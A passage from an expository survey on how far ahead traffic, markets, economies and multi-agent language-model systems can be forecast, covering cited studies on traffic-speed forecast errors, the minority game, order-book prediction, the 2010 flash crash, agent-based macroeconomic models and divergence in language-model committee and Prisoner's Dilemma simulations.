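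A traffic service may be able to prevent such swings by choosing what it tells drivers. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026) analysed parallel roads whose drivers favour the route reported as faster, in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*. They identified a class of reports based on current traffic density that guarantees a single stable equilibrium and keeps traffic flowing freely. The guarantee applies only to their model of how drivers respond.

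There is little evidence yet about automated cars that choose their own routes in real cities. *RouteRL* (2025), which presents a simulator that developers can use to study them, describes their routing strategies and their effect on other traffic as unknown.

### Forecast errors on real roads

On real roads, errors in traffic speed forecasts grow quickly at first and then more slowly. *CIWI-CKT* (2026) reports average errors on Los Angeles freeways of 1.48 mph at 5 minutes, 2.35 at 15, 2.86 at 30 and 3.12 at 60. Its percentage improvements over a competing model, STGP, imply that STGP's errors are about 2.3, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.2 mph. These also grow more slowly at longer horizons, although the paper describes competing models' errors as growing exponentially. A likely reason for the slowdown is that forecasts an hour ahead rely mostly on the usual traffic for that time of day, which can be estimated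 without knowing the current state exactly.

City traffic forecasts show a similar but weaker increase in error. In *A Road-Conditioned Traffic Movie Prediction Network with Spatiotemporal and Structure-Consistent Learning* (2026), an established model's error is about 43% higher at 60 minutes than at 5 minutes in both Berlin and Antwerp. The increase also depends on the model. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) reports that its own model is more accurate at 60 minutes than several others are at 30.

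*Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) compares learned models with a baseline, the historical average for the same hour, which shows how much of their accuracy comes from current information. The error in estimated travel times was 37% to 56% lower than the baseline's for the current hour, but for most models only 27% to 36% lower for the next hour. The models' forecast horizon against this baseline was therefore longer than an hour.

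These averages hide how large the errors are at the times that matter most to drivers. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose forecasting models on congestion-prone stretches of California freeway. They sorted the forecast periods into free flow (above 55 mph throughout), congestion (below 25 mph throughout) and transitions. For the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error at 60 minutes was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph during transitions. In both the Bay Area and Los Angeles, reported errors were roughly 1 to 3 mph in free flow and 1 to 5 mph in steady congestion, so established jams were fairly easy to forecast.

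During a transition, traffic usually either stays near 65 mph or collapses to below 20 mph. The models tended to predict a speed in between, which rarely lasts. Their uncertainty ranges had the same fault, and those meant to contain the true speed 90% of the time did so as little as 55% of the time. Ranges based on a simple record of what had followed similar speeds in the past contained the true speed about 82% of the time, because they included both possibilities. However, the average error of this method in Los Angeles was more than twice as large as the models'.

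Wang and colleagues classified each period by what happened in it, which a forecaster couldn't know beforehand. Their result shows where errors occur, but doesn't give an overseer a way to recognise an unreliable forecast in advance. The data are from 2012 and 2017, so they show little about how newer navigation apps affect predictability. *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (2025) likewise argues that standard error scores don't test whether a model can predict sudden breakdowns and recoveries.

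The forecast horizon can be short if the tolerance is strict. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) uses an error limit of 10%, which is common in traffic management. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026) forecast freeway traffic around Los Angeles during the January 2025 wildfire evacuations. On one freeway, the error was 12% at one hour and 25% at six hours, so even the one-hour forecast exceeded that limit. The longer forecasts were also harder because they ran from a quiet night into the morning rush.

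A biased model can have a short forecast horizon even in ordinary traffic. *Ultra-fast Traffic Nowcasting and Control via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation* (2026) simulated individual drivers on a Chicago test network and compared its forecasts with known traffic counts. The forecasts were off by an average of 6.9 vehicles per minute on each road, always in the same direction. Over an hour, this error adds up to about 400 vehicles per road.

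For choosing a route, knowing the usual traffic pattern can be nearly as good as knowing current traffic. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) found that routes based on ten-minute-old traffic data took an average of 1.15 minutes longer than the best route in hindsight, and routes based only on recurring patterns did almost as well. All methods did worse between 3 and 7 pm, when traffic varied most. In about a quarter of trips, the recurring pattern gave a better route than live data, because live routing sometimes sent drivers on a long detour around a slowdown that soon cleared.

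## Markets and economies

Traders can profit from a pattern in prices only while few others know about it, because acting on even a sound forecast weakens the pattern it relies on. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $101 at three o'clock every afternoon. Traders who notice will buy it a few minutes earlier, which pushes up the earlier price. Others then buy earlier still, until the remaining rise at three o'clock is too small to cover the cost of trading.

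### The minority game

The minority game is a simple model of how far traders can remove such patterns. *Crab effect, advantage law, silver medal and other applications* describes the standard version, in which an odd number of players, N, repeatedly choose one of two sides, such as buying or selling. The players on the less crowded side win. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories.

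A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose after every possible history. Each player receives a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After each round, the player gives a point to each of its strategies that would have led it to the winning side, including any it didn't use. The player then follows the strategy with the most points.

To measure how much the past still reveals, let A be the number of players who choose the first side minus the number who choose the second. The leftover predictability is

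H = (1/2^m) Σ_μ ⟨A|μ⟩²,

where ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average of A over all rounds that follow history μ. If the first side attracts six more players than the second after a particular history, on average, a newcomer who sees that history should choose the second side. H is zero when no history gives such a hint.

Whether H is zero depends mainly on the ratio α = 2^m/N. The ratio uses 2^m rather than the much larger number of possible strategies because, as *On the Minority Game* points out, most strategies are nearly identical. Two strategies may differ in their response to only one history. With m = 5, there are 32 histories and about 4.3 billion strategies, but only about 2 × 2^m of them, or 64, are substantially different. When there are many more players than that, large groups of players follow almost the same strategy and end up on the same side.

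For players with two strategies each, *Minority Games* (2008) puts the transition at α = 0.3374. H is zero below this value and positive above it, where some histories predict the next winner. A game with 101 players and m = 6 has an α of 0.63, so it is partly predictable. Adding players lowers α, and the predictability disappears at about 190 players. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, explains that the new players reduce the predictability by exploiting it.

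Even below the transition, the outcomes aren't completely random. *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* reports that the side that won after a given history tends to lose the next time that history occurs. The strategies that picked the winner gained points, so more players use them the next time and make that side too crowded. The players can't exploit this pattern because their strategies depend only on the last m results. H measures what is predictable to someone with the same memory as the players, so an overseer with full logs may be able to forecast more.

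The size of the imbalance can also be predictable when its direction isn't. If 101 players tossed coins, one side would typically outnumber the other by about 10. *Minority Games* reports that imbalances are smallest near the transition, where they are well below the coin-toss level. Far below the transition, crowding makes them larger than if everyone had chosen at random. An observer there who saw only the last m results couldn't tell which side would win the next round, but could forecast that the two sides would probably be very uneven.

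The value of 0.34 applies only to this model. Real traders can stay out of the market, invent new strategies and trade different amounts, so counting the traders in a stock market won't reveal whether the market is predictable.

### How quickly order-book forecasts lose their value

Real markets remain somewhat predictable at very short lead times. An exchange's order book lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. The mid-price is halfway between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If only a few shares are for sale at the lowest price and many traders are waiting to buy, the shares for sale will probably run out first, which raises the mid-price.

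Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart (2022), in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets*, tested whether neural networks could use order book data to predict returns on the Nasdaq exchange. Their baseline ignored the order book and always used the past frequencies of rises, falls and unchanged prices as its probabilities. They found short-term predictability to be "ubiquitous".

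Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Event History Over Scale*, measured how forecast accuracy declines with lead time. Their models predicted whether the mid-price of two US shares and of electricity on a European exchange would rise, fall or stay about the same. For each outcome, the F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it predicted. The table gives the average of the three scores for the best model at each lead time, where 1 is perfect. The study measured lead times in order-book updates, so the times in seconds and minutes are averages.

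| Market | 100 updates ahead | 200 updates | 500 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.667 (0.45 s) | 0.537 (0.9 s) | 0.445 (2.3 s) | 0.400 (4.5 s) |
| Bank of America | 0.735 (5 s) | 0.592 (10 s) | 0.455 (25 s) | 0.393 (50 s) |
| Electricity | 0.659 (2.2 min) | 0.586 (4.3 min) | 0.517 (11 min) | 0.472 (22 min) |

Always predicting "about the same" scores only 0.19 to 0.26 at the shortest lead time. Random guessing is a harder baseline to beat, since it would score about 0.33 for the two shares and about 0.3 for electricity. The models' advantage over guessing shrank by about 80% for Apple as the lead time grew from half a second to 4.5 seconds, and by about 85% for Bank of America as it grew from 5 to 50 seconds. The models still did better than guessing at the longest lead times, so their forecast horizons against this baseline are longer than the table shows.

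Part of this decline comes from how Schaurecker and colleagues defined a price change. To reduce noise, they sampled the price every ten updates and compared the average of ten past samples with the average of ten future ones. If the price has just risen, it is already above its recent average, so the future average will probably be above it too, even if the price now moves at random. For a random price, this effect would account for about 43% of the variance in the measured change at the shortest lead time, but only 3% at the longest. The high scores at short lead times therefore overstate how well the models predict new movements.

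*Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) found lower accuracy when it measured changes from the current price instead. Its model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guesses. The paper also distinguishes predicting whether the price will move from predicting its direction. A model can score well across all three outcomes (up, down and unchanged) by recognising calm periods, which doesn't tell a trader whether to buy or sell.

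Schaurecker and colleagues also used the whole test period to decide how large a change counted as a rise or fall. They warn that a live system couldn't do this, so its scores might differ. Berti and Kasneci (2025) report in *TLOB* that existing order-book models don't generalise well across market conditions.

An accurate forecast may still be worthless to a trader. Suppose traders can buy a share at $10.01 and sell it at $10.00, and a model correctly predicts that both prices will rise by half a cent. A trader who buys now and sells after the rise would lose half a cent. *Deep limit order book forecasting* finds that high forecasting power doesn't necessarily produce usable trading signals. This helps explain why predictable price patterns survive, since trading on them would remove them but isn't profitable.

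### When the forecaster places an order

A forecast based on recorded data describes a market in which the agent didn't trade. Suppose an agent predicts that a share will soon rise by two cents and decides to buy 1,000 shares to profit from the rise. The order book has 200 for sale at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 500 at $10.03. The agent buys them all at an average price of $10.023, and its own order raises the lowest asking price from $10.01 to $10.04.

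Other programs then detect that 1,000 shares have disappeared from the order book. Some may forecast a further rise and buy, while others may offer more shares at the higher price. As with replayed traffic, we can't tell from the recording which would have happened. Even an order that hasn't traded yet can change the outcome, because other programs use the number of shares waiting to be bought or sold in their own forecasts.

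Developers can simulate these reactions instead of replaying a record. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) simulates orders for Bund futures (contracts on German government bonds). In this kind of model, the chance of each new order depends on the orders already waiting, so an extra order from the agent changes what follows. To test the forecasts, the model started from real order books and simulated the next 500 events. The simulations predicted price moves with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the possible outcomes) of 0.63, better than a neural network trained directly for the task. But the test didn't add any orders from an agent, so it doesn't show whether the simulated traders would react realistically to one.

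### Markets of language-model traders

Experiments with language models avoid the problem of missing reactions, because every trader responds to the others. These experiments build on laboratory markets, in which people trade an asset whose true value they can calculate from its dividends. Human traders often push the price far above this value before it crashes.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with language models as the traders. In some markets every trader was a copy of the same model, while others mixed different models. Prices mostly stayed near the true value, with only a weak tendency towards bubbles, so a forecast based on the bubbles and crashes of human experiments would have been wrong. The models' strategies also varied less than people's do.

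Instructions can change how AI agents trade. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told models to act as different kinds of trader, such as value investors, who look for underpriced shares, or momentum traders, who buy shares that have been rising. The models kept to these roles, and the simulated markets had both bubbles and periods when prices reacted too slowly to news. He also warns that similar prompts could make many agents act alike and destabilise a market. An overseer would therefore need to know the traders' instructions as well as which models they use.

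How prices behave also depends on the type of feedback in the market. In a market with positive feedback, an expected rise makes people buy, which raises the price. In a market with negative feedback, such as a crop market, farmers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. In experiments with people, prices usually settle quickly under negative feedback but can drift away from the true value for a long time under positive feedback. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reproduced this difference using language models with a memory of three previous rounds and a setting that made their answers more varied. The models still differed from one another less than people do, so their markets are weak evidence about the range of outcomes in a market with human traders.

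### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Interactions among trading programs had already moved too quickly for the people responsible for them to keep up. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the best-known case in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Share prices had already fallen that day when, at 2:32 pm, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These futures contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

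High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they began reselling them, and the E-Mini fell by about 3%. Much of the trading was these programs passing contracts back and forth, but it still counted as volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Its designers may have expected high volume to mean plenty of buyers, but by then this was no longer true.

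In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

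Meanwhile, many programs that traded individual shares had paused or withdrawn because of the sudden price changes, leaving some shares with almost no real buyers or sellers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000. By about 3:00, most shares were again trading close to their true value.

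The automatic pause came less than five minutes after the steep fall began, so people had very little time to understand the problem and agree on a response. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, which remained open to dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

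A forecast for the end of the afternoon would have been easier than one for the next few minutes. At 2:40, a prediction that the E-Mini would be at about the same price at 3:00 would have been much closer than the same prediction for 2:45.

### How to simulate a whole economy

Forecasts for whole economies cover quarters or years instead of seconds. Most start from a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which predicts next quarter's growth as a constant plus a fixed fraction of this quarter's growth. If that fraction is 0.4, only about 3% of an unusually good quarter's effect remains a year later, so the forecast is almost the same as the long-run average.

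The AR(1) baseline is hard to beat. *MACROCAST* (2026) tested a neural network on 123 economic series. The network's typical error was 2.9% lower than AR(1)'s one month ahead, but only 0.5% lower twelve months ahead.

An agent-based model simulates the decisions of individual households, firms and banks. Older models started from an invented economy and aimed only to reproduce general features, such as recessions of a realistic size. To forecast a real economy, the simulation has to start from that economy's actual condition. Poledna, Miess and colleagues did this for Austria in 2023, and describe their model as the first of its kind to compete with standard economic forecasts.

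In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 38 countries. They used national accounts, company records and household surveys to give the simulated agents realistic incomes, debts and stocks of goods. Each simulated household or firm represents 1,000 real ones. They also took some of the model's settings, such as tax rates, from published data.

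The simulation then advances one quarter at a time. Firms first predict demand, mainly by adding expected growth to their latest sales. A firm that sold 10,000 bicycle lights and expects 1% growth plans for sales of 10,100, then adjusts its production for unsold stock and possible shortages of workers or materials. Firms hire workers, households decide how much to spend, and banks decide whom to lend to. Buyers and sellers then trade, and the results become the starting point for the next quarter. Researchers repeat the simulation many times with different random draws.

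Some of the model's settings can't be measured directly, such as how much a firm lets a shortage of workers limit its plans. Wiese and colleagues chose values for seven of these by comparing simulations with past data. In all 38 countries, the model forecast best with three of them switched off. Those three would have let each firm adjust its prices and growth plans to its own circumstances. Without them, firms relied mainly on shared predictions, even though the model is meant to represent differences between firms.

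### Accuracy from one quarter to three years

Wiese and colleagues forecast five quantities from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. Their model had lower errors than Poledna and colleagues' earlier model in 33 of the 38 countries. The table shows AR(1)'s error in thousandths, followed by how much lower the new model's error was.

| Period forecast | GDP | Inflation | Household consumption | Government consumption | Investment |
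|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 7 (41%) | 8 (44%) | 7 (60%) | 8 (73%) | 28 (62%) |
| 2 quarters | 9 (43%) | 10 (55%) | 10 (55%) | 10 (71%) | 39 (53%) |
| 3 quarters | 10 (38%) | 12 (49%) | 10 (35%) | 11 (67%) | 41 (51%) |
| 1 year | 10 (43%) | 12 (50%) | 11 (38%) | 12 (59%) | 43 (57%) |
| 2 years | 10 (63%) | 12 (59%) | 11 (47%) | 12 (48%) | 45 (61%) |
| 3 years | 11 (62%) | 12 (63%) | 12 (44%) | 13 (45%) | 49 (58%) |

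For GDP, these figures imply that the model's error was about 0.004 over both one quarter and three years. Each error covers the whole forecast period, so the three-year figure includes the easier early quarters. The similar errors therefore don't mean that the model could forecast a quarter three years ahead as well as the next one.

The comparison may also favour the new model. Wiese and colleagues scored individual simulated paths, apparently for AR(1) as well, rather than the average of many paths. As shown earlier for weather, a realistic path can have twice the mean squared error of a forecast of the average. A model whose paths vary less therefore has an advantage, even if it doesn't predict the economy any better.

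Later tests found much smaller improvements. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) tested the model by Poledna and colleagues on Austria and Italy, averaging 500 simulations. With one simulated agent for every 1,000 in Austria, the model's GDP forecast error was 8% lower than that of AR(1) at one quarter, 1% lower at four quarters and 9% higher at twelve, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The AR(1) error itself grew almost fivefold between one quarter and twelve.

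Di Domenico and colleagues also found that the number of agents did not affect accuracy. A simulation with one agent for every 100,000 people in Austria was as accurate as one that included everybody. They suggest this is because all the agents share the same economic forecasts and those in the same industry behave almost identically. Whatever its starting date, the model soon returned to roughly the same average forecast.

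In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) ran a revised version of this model for many European countries, forecasting a year ahead from starting dates between 2010 and 2019. The model predicted investment better than a simple autoregression in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression was often better for GDP and inflation.

Very simple simulations can also do well in calm years. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, used about 2,000 simulated workers and a table showing how much each of 64 industries buys from the others. The model adjusts until it reproduces this table, then runs freely for 12 months. Across five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, its forecasts of Austrian growth had an average error of 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.54 points for predicting 2% every year.

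Over all nine years, however, the error was 1.22 points, and the constant forecast of 2% would have been more accurate. In the four years affected by the European debt crisis, the model predicted growth of about 2.5% to 3.2%, while actual growth was at most 1.1%. A forecaster can't know in advance which years will be normal. The model also overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points, which Jaraiz attributes to its assumption that foreign demand stays strong.

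In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave simulated households decision rules learned from survey data. The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. This is an easy test because these levels change slowly. In an economy that grows by 2%, repeating last year's output gives an error of only about 2%. The model did worse on sudden changes such as the 2020 pandemic.

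### Why totals are easier to forecast than prices

In the same study, the simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but the model was much worse at predicting how individual households would change their behaviour, especially their working hours.

Totals are easier to forecast than their parts, partly because individual errors cancel out. Suppose an economy has 10,000 firms of equal size, and each firm's sales typically differ from its forecast by 20%. If these errors are independent, total sales will typically differ from their forecast by only 0.2%. But if the errors of any two firms have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error in the total is 2%, and adding more firms hardly reduces it. If many firms used the same AI model to make decisions, this correlation could rise, and the total would become harder to forecast even if each firm were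 as predictable as before.

Economic totals also change slowly. Most people who have a job this quarter will have one next quarter, and factories last for years. A share price can change immediately, because it depends on what traders expect to happen later. If everyone expects the economy to grow, the price already reflects that growth, and its next move depends mostly on news that nobody predicted.

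Traders have a reason to buy when a price rise is predictable, and to keep buying until the predictable rise disappears, but nobody can profit in the same way by removing predictable GDP growth. Governments and central banks may respond to a recession forecast, but their actions usually take months to affect the economy.

Meligrana and colleagues found that a single simulation of their model is sensitive to tiny changes in its settings, even when the random draws stay the same. Firms can hire only whole workers, so a tiny change can decide whether a firm hires someone, and the effects spread from there. From the second simulated quarter onwards, the agents' revised expectations amplified even the computer's rounding errors. Most of these differences cancel out across many simulations, so a forecaster can still use the average.

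Errors don't cancel out when a crisis affects everyone at once. Di Domenico and colleagues' model didn't predict Italy's debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, report more success with a model of the euro area. It predicted the start of the 2008–09 recession without being given an outside shock, which they attribute to feedback between agents that standard models simplify away. But they built the model after the crisis, when economists already knew which kinds of feedback had mattered. A forecast published before the next crisis would be a stronger test.

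## How small differences grow among language-model agents

A tiny change can alter what a language model writes, much as one altered firms' hiring in Meligrana and colleagues' simulated economy. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a small difference in the calculation can change which token comes next. When several models respond to each other, a different token in one model's message changes what the others read.

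It is fairly easy to show that two runs of a group of language-model agents diverge, but harder to show that the group magnifies a difference more than a single model would.

### Where the differences come from

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program always pick the most probable token. Even then, commercial models can give different answers to the same question, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

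One reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Many models use a 16-bit number format with about the same precision.

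The order of addition changes because companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch sizes as the largest source of these differences. As a remedy, it presents software that adds numbers the same way whatever the batch size.

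Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave "know" a higher probability (49.75%) than "have" (43.91%) on one computer set-up, but gave "have" a slightly higher probability (46.65%) than "know" (46.64%) on another. They tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. This variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

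Most rounding errors have no effect. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny change to a model's input usually either vanishes in the first few layers or grows rapidly. When they set up a near-tie between two tokens and varied the input in very small steps, the winning token changed at about 16% of the steps, in no smooth pattern.

Even two runs of the same model can separate quickly once a token differs. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared two runs of a model that started almost identically. The distance between their internal states shrank while they produced the same tokens, then jumped when one token differed. A forecaster who watched only the text would have seen no difference until then.

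Agents that use tools can also diverge for reasons outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists databases that change between runs, requests that time out, and differences in what the agent retrieves from memory. Fixing the random seed prevents none of these. The paper also describes how a small difference in text can lead to a different action. Given the same complaint, a customer-service agent might check the account in one run and pass the case to a person in another.

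### Committees that diverge after a rewording

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) built a committee of language-model agents whose runs they could repeat exactly, to separate sensitivity from such accidents. The five agents all used the same small open model on a single processor at temperature 0. For 20 rounds, they discussed a policy problem with three options. In each round, every agent read the problem, a summary of the committee's current views and the 15 most recent arguments, then wrote a new argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option. The committee made a decision after the last round.

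Shimao and colleagues gave the committee 12 problems, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Reruns with nothing changed were identical. The researchers then gave the committee 20 versions of each problem: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

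The committee's views still drifted apart over the rounds in nearly all the problems, and the final decision often changed. The effect on decisions was especially strong in four problems, on health, income, speech and climate. An overseer could therefore replay one discussion perfectly but be unable to forecast the committee's decision on a reworded question.

To test whether discussion caused this, Shimao and colleagues also had the agents judge each problem once, independently. Rewording changed some of these decisions too, but usually fewer, so discussion probably added to an existing sensitivity. But the comparison doesn't show that the agents' influence on one another was responsible, because a single agent that argued with itself for 20 rounds might drift just as far.

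The agents also reread the problem in every round, so the rewording could keep pushing their views in the same direction. The distance between runs could therefore have grown because of this repeated influence as well as the amplification of an initial difference.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Shimao and colleagues measured how far apart the runs were by averaging the five agents' preferences in each round. If one run's averages for the three options are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. With 20 runs there are 190 pairs, and D(t) is the average distance over all pairs in round t:

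D(t) = (2 / (R(R − 1))) Σ_{i<j} ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖.

Here R is the number of runs and p_i(t) is the committee's average preference in run i. If D(t) grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line whose slope is the growth rate λ. Shimao and colleagues fitted this line to rounds 3 to 20.

They also measured the rate for committees of commercial models. Repeated runs used identical wording at temperature 0, so the differences between them came from the companies' systems. Some committees used five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, while others mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In some committees, each agent had a role, such as chairing the discussion or defending people's rights. The table shows the results for one health problem. Doubling time is ln 2 divided by λ.

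| Committee | Growth rate per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |

Suppose two runs are 0.05 apart and an overseer can tolerate a distance of 0.2. The distance reaches that limit after doubling twice, so the forecast horizon would be about 15 rounds for the fastest-diverging committee and 63 for the slowest. Roles and a mixture of models each increased the rate of divergence when added alone, but a committee with both diverged more slowly than one with only the mixture. An overseer therefore couldn't estimate the rate for a new design by adding up the effects of its features.

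The 63-round figure is an extrapolation, because no run lasted more than 20 rounds. The slowest committee's distance grew by less than half during the fit, so nobody observed it double. The growth also can't continue forever, because if each agent's preferences add up to 1, two committees can never be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart.

A positive rate doesn't prove that the growth is exponential either. If the commercial systems added new random differences in every round and nothing magnified them, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, like the randomly moving price described earlier. Fitting the same line to rounds 3 to 20 would then give a rate of about 0.051, close to two of the four rates in the table. A distance that started at zero and grew by the same amount each round would give about 0.102, higher than any rate in the table.

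The distance in round 20 would double by about round 33 if it grew exponentially at a rate of 0.0519 per round, but not until round 80 if it grew with the square root of the number of rounds.

Shimao and colleagues accept that the commercial runs are weaker evidence of amplification than the repeatable ones, and they don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense. Their results show clearly that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a committee's discussion repeatable, but give much less information about how far ahead anyone could forecast a longer discussion.

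### Shorter memories and the chair

When Shimao and colleagues let agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the growth rate fell in all four problems. With five agents, 15 arguments cover three full rounds, while three cover less than one. Showing only the latest argument also lowered the rate in both problems where they tried it. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reacting to old arguments. Forgetting had a similar effect on the learners in games with random payoffs, although those learners forgot payoffs rather than messages.

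Removing the chair's role also slowed the divergence in all five problems tested, though the evidence was strong in only two. The chair combines the others' arguments, so a change in its summary can reach everyone at once. Neither shortening the memory nor removing the chair's role eliminated the divergence. Shimao and colleagues didn't measure whether either step made the decisions worse.

### Following a single changed word

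In a later experiment, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*) replayed a repeatable committee discussion up to a chosen token, slightly altered the model's internal numbers at that point only, and let the discussion continue. They compared tokens that had scored just above an alternative with tokens that had scored far above it.

Altering a model's internal state changed the text within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 tests on close calls and in none of 2,560 tests on clear winners. The largest alterations were as big as the internal state, far bigger than a rounding error. Alterations of at most a tenth of that size changed the text in 3.7% of tests on close calls and in none of the tests on clear winners. An overseer who can see a model's probabilities could therefore tell in advance where a discussion is most likely to split.

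Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. The text remained different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only four, including three where the decision itself changed. Later agents could ignore a changed word or reach the same conclusion in another way. A forecast of the decision could therefore be correct long after a forecast of the exact words had failed.

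Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected these 15 cases, so the results don't show how often a stray token changes a decision in normal use. They also say they haven't separated the committee's effect from the model's own sensitivity. They propose comparing a committee with a single agent, and with agents that can't read each other's messages.

### The same persona in a different format

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reported a related problem in simulations of people's opinions, where the results depended on minor wording changes and even on blank spaces in the agents' instructions.

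Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, directly tested whether interaction increases this sensitivity. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing each time whether to cooperate or to betray the other player ("defect"). Ye and colleagues gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who tries to maximise its long-term payoff, but wrote it as prose, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each condition 30 times with models from four families.

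When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose description and 23.0% with the bulleted list. The two formats had slightly different wording but nearly the same content.

This is a failure of a distributional forecast. Someone who had watched 30 games with the prose description could reasonably have expected almost constant cooperation in the next one. Watching more games in the same format would have strengthened that expectation without showing how the agents would behave when given a bulleted list.

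To measure the effect of interaction, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied its opponent's previous move. The table shows by how many percentage points each model's cooperation changed with the format, both on average against the four programs and against a copy of itself. The averages are based on the size of each change, regardless of whether cooperation rose or fell.

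| Model | Prose vs list: programs | Prose vs list: copy | Prose vs table: programs | Prose vs table: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the difference between prose and the list in three families and damped it in the fourth. It damped the difference between prose and the table for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, so the same model can amplify one small change and damp another. DeepSeek's small increase in the last column could be due to chance.

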